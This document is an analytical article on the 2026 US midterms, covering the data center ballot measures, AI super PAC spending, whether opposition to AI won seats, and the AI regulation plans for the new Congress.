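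Some higher counts cover a longer period. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counted 46 results against data centers and one in favor in 2026 up to November 13. That total is consistent with 41 measures in November and six earlier ones, such as a vote in Port Washington, Wisconsin, that gave residents a say over large tax incentives. The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour* attributes the figure of 45 to Redbud Consulting, which may have used a broader definition.

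The most common type of measure, especially in the Midwest, capped a data center's electrical demand, usually at 25 megawatts. WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) reports that twelve Ohio cities used their charters to ban the largest facilities. Other measures only delayed construction for 180 days, and a ballot question in Downe Township, New Jersey, was nonbinding.

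A 25-megawatt cap would block the huge campuses that companies want for AI while allowing many ordinary data centers. That suits safety advocates who want less computing power available for training, provided the developer does not build elsewhere. It is less welcome to populists because it could benefit the owners of existing data centers and approved projects. The National Law Review noted that state law often protects approved projects, and that existing data centers may be able to charge higher rents with less new competition.

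The results also came from places likely to oppose data centers. Residents, not officials, started more than half of the measures, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so many of the votes took place where opponents had already organized. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which voted 325 to 105 against stricter reviews of large developments. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the mayor objected to calling the vote a referendum on data centers. The measure's organizer told The Straits Times that the town had worded the ballot question so unfavorably that "even I would've voted no."

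A month later, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, also sided with a developer. About 65% of roughly 1,006 voters voted to let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a $6.6 billion data center, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). The company must repay the bonds. It was already building, so residents were deciding only on the financing and a 30-year tax break. The company had given $150,000 to the local schools, and Debra Hobbs, who had helped force the vote, thought its local spending had won people over.

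### The campaign against data centers and billionaires

Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centers, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and accused him of giving $2.5 billion to "out of state corporations and billionaires." Brown won 50% to 45.1%. In South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, Annie Andrews beat Senator Darline Graham after running advertisements about "Data Center Darline."

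Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate moratorium on new data centers, became the first Democrat elected governor of Texas in more than three decades. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there, described American politics as "top versus bottom" rather than left versus right (Common Dreams, 2026). Elon Musk had spent about $224 million in Texas, mostly to help their opponents and other Republicans. Estimates of his national spending range from $445 million to $474 million, several times as much as that of either AI super PAC network.

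Will Lawrence came closest to combining AI safety and left-wing economic populism in one campaign. A cofounder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, he unseated Representative Tom Barrett in Michigan with a platform that included Medicare for All and a federal moratorium on data centers. He also called for a pause on AI development. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an *In These Times* article by two leaders of the progressive group Make the Road Action, says he spoke about household costs, lost jobs and AI safety.

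### Why the AI groups mostly avoided close races

The AI super PACs had focused mainly on the primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis of federal records. Leading the Future, a network that favors light regulation, spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

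The network's largest risk was backing Graham. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on that effort, Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future finished the election with a little over $20 million unspent. In These Times says the network held back because it feared that its support would hurt candidates. Graham's defeat is consistent with that fear, but one loss in such a bad year for Republicans is not good evidence that the fear was justified.

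NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed over the whole election cycle won (85%). Public First, the rival network with ties to Anthropic, backed 17 candidates, of whom 10 won (59%). As in the primaries, these rates mostly reflect which candidates each network chose to support.

The networks' total spending is also uncertain. Public First put its own at more than $63 million, and NDTV Profit gives at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Those figures add up to more than $117 million, but Stan cites a tracker that counted only $79 million from all AI super PACs in House and Senate races. The higher total probably includes costs other than advertising for or against particular candidates.

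The winning candidates backed by Public First included Scott Wiener. It had given $3 million to a separate committee that supported him, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, so records of Public First's own advertising did not show any help for him. Another winner, Manny Rutinel, had helped write Colorado's 2024 AI law, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems. That is a concern of AI ethics, so Public First was not judging candidates only by their work on catastrophic risk.

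Several Republicans whom Public First supported lost. This was a setback for safety advocates who want to avoid a partisan divide, because they had spent money cultivating these candidates as allies in Congress.

### Whether opposition to AI won seats

Newsweek rated every member of Congress on a scale from "AI Skeptic" to "AI Booster" and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were boosters. It published this the morning after the election, when some races were still undecided. More importantly, it did not say how many of the Republicans who kept their seats in similar districts were also boosters.

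Suppose 60 Republicans were running in competitive districts and 15 lost, 13 of them boosters. The meaning of that result depends on how many boosters there were to begin with:

| Boosters among the 60 Republicans | Boosters who lost | Other Republicans who lost |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 13 of 52 (25%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| 30 | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |

Favoring AI made no difference in the first case, while boosters were about six times as likely to lose in the second. Newsweek's figures do not show which case is closer to the truth, although Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 out of 5 on data centers, which is on the booster side of the scale. If most Republicans were boosters, most defeated Republicans would be boosters regardless of what voters thought of AI.

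Newsweek says that two of the five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent," had booster scores, but two of five is 40%. The 60% figure seems to include Graham, whom Newsweek mentions because she received money from AI donors, not because of her score.

More Perfect Union, a left-wing media outlet, made a similar claim based on the candidates who won. Slade, Stockton and colleagues found that at least 47 successful congressional candidates had supported a federal moratorium, and that 17 of them took seats from Republicans. They did not say how many moratorium supporters lost, or how other Democrats did in comparable districts. Their article also gives two different results for the ballot measures. Faiz Shakir, the Sanders adviser who accused safety groups of "coziness" with the industry, founded More Perfect Union, so the outlet has a political interest in showing that Sanders's proposal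 wins elections.

The cost of living was a bigger issue for voters than AI. In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, while nearly nine in ten said the same of the cost of living, according to Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026). Voters could name as many factors as they liked, so the 56% does not measure how many votes AI decided. In October, Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) ranked AI 11th of 16 issues, with 44% of registered voters calling it very important.

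Trump was unpopular for reasons that had little to do with AI. Nearly two-thirds of voters blamed him for rising costs, and three-quarters were dissatisfied with or angry about the country's direction. A president's party usually loses House seats in a midterm election, and this was the largest Democratic landslide in Congress in half a century, according to The New Republic. Democrats won 259 House seats and could have lost 41 of them without losing the majority, so data centers decided control of the House only if they decided more than 40 races.

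The issue could still have mattered in particular places. In southern New Jersey, Representative Jeff Van Drew, who had won by 17 points in 2024, lost by three. He had supported a large data center in Cumberland County before backing away from it. The winner, Zack Mullock, told The New Republic that he did not know how much the project had contributed to the result. He said voters had most often asked whether he would be "a decent human being," with affordability a distant second. Mullock won his highest share of the vote in Cumberland County, but it would be more useful to know whether opinion there had moved further since 2024 than in neighboring counties.

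Opposition to data centers often did not change how people voted. Most Republicans did not want one in their community but still voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) has better evidence of an effect. It surveyed 1,000 adults in August and found that opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. However, some people may have turned against data centers because Trump was promoting them or because a candidate they already liked opposed them.

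Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, a Democrat friendly to the technology industry, lost to the progressive Angela Gonzalez-Torres. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports AI regulation, spent more than $1 million against him. The swing against Republicans cannot explain his loss, but challengers from the left have beaten sitting Democrats for many other reasons, so the race is only weak evidence that AI as an issue can change votes.

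Researchers could learn more by comparing the districts that the Democratic House campaign committee targeted. The committee promoted advertisements about AI and data centers in nearly half of them. If Democrats gained more ground in those districts than in the others, after allowing for past results and total spending, the case that the issue won seats would be much stronger.

Electricity bills are part of the cost of living, so the two explanations overlap. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption," and that data centers involved both. Data centers may have helped Democrats by giving voters a local example of a complaint they already had. An Ohio voter already angry about prices, for instance, could see a data center benefiting from a tax break.

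### What people were voting against

The August survey asked people to explain their views of data centers in their own words. Environmental damage came first at 28%, followed by noise and other effects on quality of life at 15%. Another 13% distrusted AI or the industry, and 10% mentioned utility costs.

Organizers who knocked on doors heard more about money. Jamil Davis of Black Voters Matter told Capital B that people in northern Florida brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time. Make the Road Action said more than 77% of the voters it surveyed in northeastern Pennsylvania were worried about the growth of data centers, especially because of their electric bills. Concern about bills may have been so much higher than in the open-ended survey because the group asked about a problem it was campaigning on, and because electricity prices differ from place to place.

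Some ballot measure organizers cared most about land. Joel Specht of Conneaut, Ohio, told WVXU that they did not want usable farmland developed for any purpose. Water also came up in the survey, and one Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

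Canvassers often heard voters worry about jobs, but this worry was less common in the best-known advertisements against data centers, which dealt with subsidies, prices and the candidates' ties to rich donors. Make the Road Action's canvassers also heard complaints about technology companies that help immigration agents with surveillance.

Loss of control was a minor theme at most. One person in the August survey wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment," but the 13% who distrusted AI also included people who disliked the companies, so the share worried about losing control was probably much smaller. In exit polls, a majority of voters said AI would do society more harm than good (57% according to The New Republic, two-thirds according to NDTV Profit). Voters could have given that answer because they were worried about layoffs, deepfakes, chatbots or extinction.

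These complaints have different remedies. A company can build its own power plant, recycle its water and choose an old industrial site instead of a farm. After the election, the industry group Infrastructure for America published a "Good Actor Pledge" with promises to pay for power and use less water. If companies kept those promises, many opponents would have less reason to fight them, but the models trained in the new data centers would be no safer.

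### How many winners warned of catastrophe

There appears to be no published count of how often winning candidates mentioned catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) offers a rough minimum. Three of the newly elected members whose plans the law firm describes have called for measures that address the safety movement's main concerns.

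Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Lawrence wants a pause on AI development, and Wiener wants federal rules to prevent AI catastrophes. There may well be others, especially among less prominent candidates. But these three are far fewer than the 47 winners who, by More Perfect Union's count, supported a halt to data center construction.

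Not all three campaigns centered on the danger from advanced AI. In his victory speech, El-Sayed talked about gas, groceries and "the money and the many." Lawrence built his campaign around local data centers, while Wiener was already known for safety legislation. Their elections show that a candidate can support strict limits on advanced AI and win, but they provide little evidence that those limits attracted voters.

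The published accounts of Brown's, Hinojosa's and Andrews's campaigns do not mention loss of control of AI. Andrews's technology platform focused on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools. A senator who won by attacking data centers did not promise her voters a safety bill, though she may support one.

### Plans for the new Congress

Greg Casar, Sanders's partner on the superintelligence ban, called the election an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake." *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that he wants the House to protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires." He thus blames the same people for lost work, concentrated power and physical danger.

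Ed Markey said Democrats would need to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas they would print. Investigations are the easiest part of the agenda, because a committee majority can demand documents and testimony without the president's agreement. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups wanted to examine government surveillance, chip exports, and how AI companies disclose safety incidents. If committees obtained internal records of the 2026 break-ins, safety researchers could learn a lot from them even if Congress passed no law.

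Legislation will be much harder. Democrats would need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. With every member present and every Democrat in favor, supporters would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Sanders's bill would therefore remain very unlikely to become law before 2029.

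Democrats had not agreed on who would handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who was due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out a special committee, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their authority. On December 1, Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI.

Ro Khanna was the most surprising convert, since he had opposed California's SB 1047. Crowell & Moring reports that he has since cosponsored the superintelligence ban and plans his own bill, which would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist and impose criminal penalties on employees who disable safety controls. His change suggests that a politician on the economic left can adopt the safety movement's central worry, though the break-ins may have persuaded him more than any alliance did.

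Some Republicans also took part. Nathaniel Moran of Texas co-chaired a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democrats. The caucus had more than two dozen members by December and planned to help Congress respond when AI systems malfunction. Rosado (2026) noted in *How Data Centers Can Survive Future Elections* that Tim Burchett of Tennessee proposed denying federal money to data centers that lack state and local approval.

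Congress may satisfy opponents of data centers without slowing AI. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill that would change the federal permitting process and direct regulators to protect electricity customers from data centers' costs. Such a law could please families worried about their electric bills. If the new process approved projects faster, companies could also get their computers sooner.

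### Preemption and chips

Republicans controlled Congress until January, but the main House bill on preemption was changing in the states' favor. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced the FRONTIER Act that summer. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new requirements on these developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

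On November 19 Trahan published a summary of changes that would make the federal rules a minimum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States could keep laws that protect people more. If Congress gave companies 72 hours to report any safety incident, California's 24-hour deadline for incidents that threaten lives would survive, but the federal rule would replace its 15-day deadline for other incidents. It is less clear what would happen to a state law that was stricter than the federal one in some respects and looser in others.

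Trahan also wanted companies to disclose and audit their work on recursive self-improvement. Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, had not agreed to her changes, so moving the bill closer to what safety advocates wanted could lose his support. Republicans had also criticized the old version. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said "three years is a lifetime in AI" when objecting to its three-year block on state rules, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

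Chip controls had a better chance of passing before January. After a scandal over Nvidia's ties to a company suspected of smuggling chips to China, members of both parties tried to add export restrictions to the annual defense bill, including a permanent ban on sales of the most advanced chips to China. Unlike the export rule in Sanders's March bill, these proposals were about national security, but they could still slow Chinese developers, which would partly address the usual objection to an American pause.

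### How safety advocates and the left read the result

Brad Carson of Public First called the election a "crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." He told Miller and colleagues that AI safety's appeal to voters would force candidates in both parties to take a critical position on technology by 2028. He also said Graham's defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you." Carson used a vote about costs and data centers as evidence for safety rules. That may be good politics, but a legislator who studies the polls could decide that cheaper electricity is enough to satisfy voters.

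Shaunna Thomas of Guardrails Alliance drew a different lesson, writing, "Econ populism won last night, full stop." Her group had spent money on AI regulation, while Carson's group had supported candidates with a range of views. The two could therefore easily back rival Democrats in 2028, even if they wanted many of the same laws.

Groundwork Action, a progressive economic group, wanted Congress to question the heads of AI, oil, drug and insurance companies about prices and profits. Make the Road Action included "safety breaches" in its list of questions for AI executives. It also called for public enforcement of safety rules, guaranteed jobs for workers threatened by automation, and a tax on AI companies. Of these post-election programs, Make the Road Action's comes closest to an agreement between safety advocates and populists, although it does not ask for a pause.

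The industry's Democratic allies denied that the party had any such mandate. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress argued that AI was a "low salience" issue, meaning that few voters ranked it among their top concerns. Polls support him on that point. But politicians also respond to what they think cost their colleagues their seats, and many now blamed data centers.

Governors may act on that belief before Congress does. The insurer Allianz estimated that 47 gigawatts of planned projects were at risk in states whose Democratic governors supported full or conditional moratoriums. Keisha Lance Bottoms, the governor-elect of Georgia, campaigned on pausing data center development. On January 12, voters in the state's Coweta County will decide whether to stop a $17 billion project and ban all other data centers there, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters force referendum in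 effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail' data center* (2026). Residents gathered more than 11,000 signatures to force the vote.
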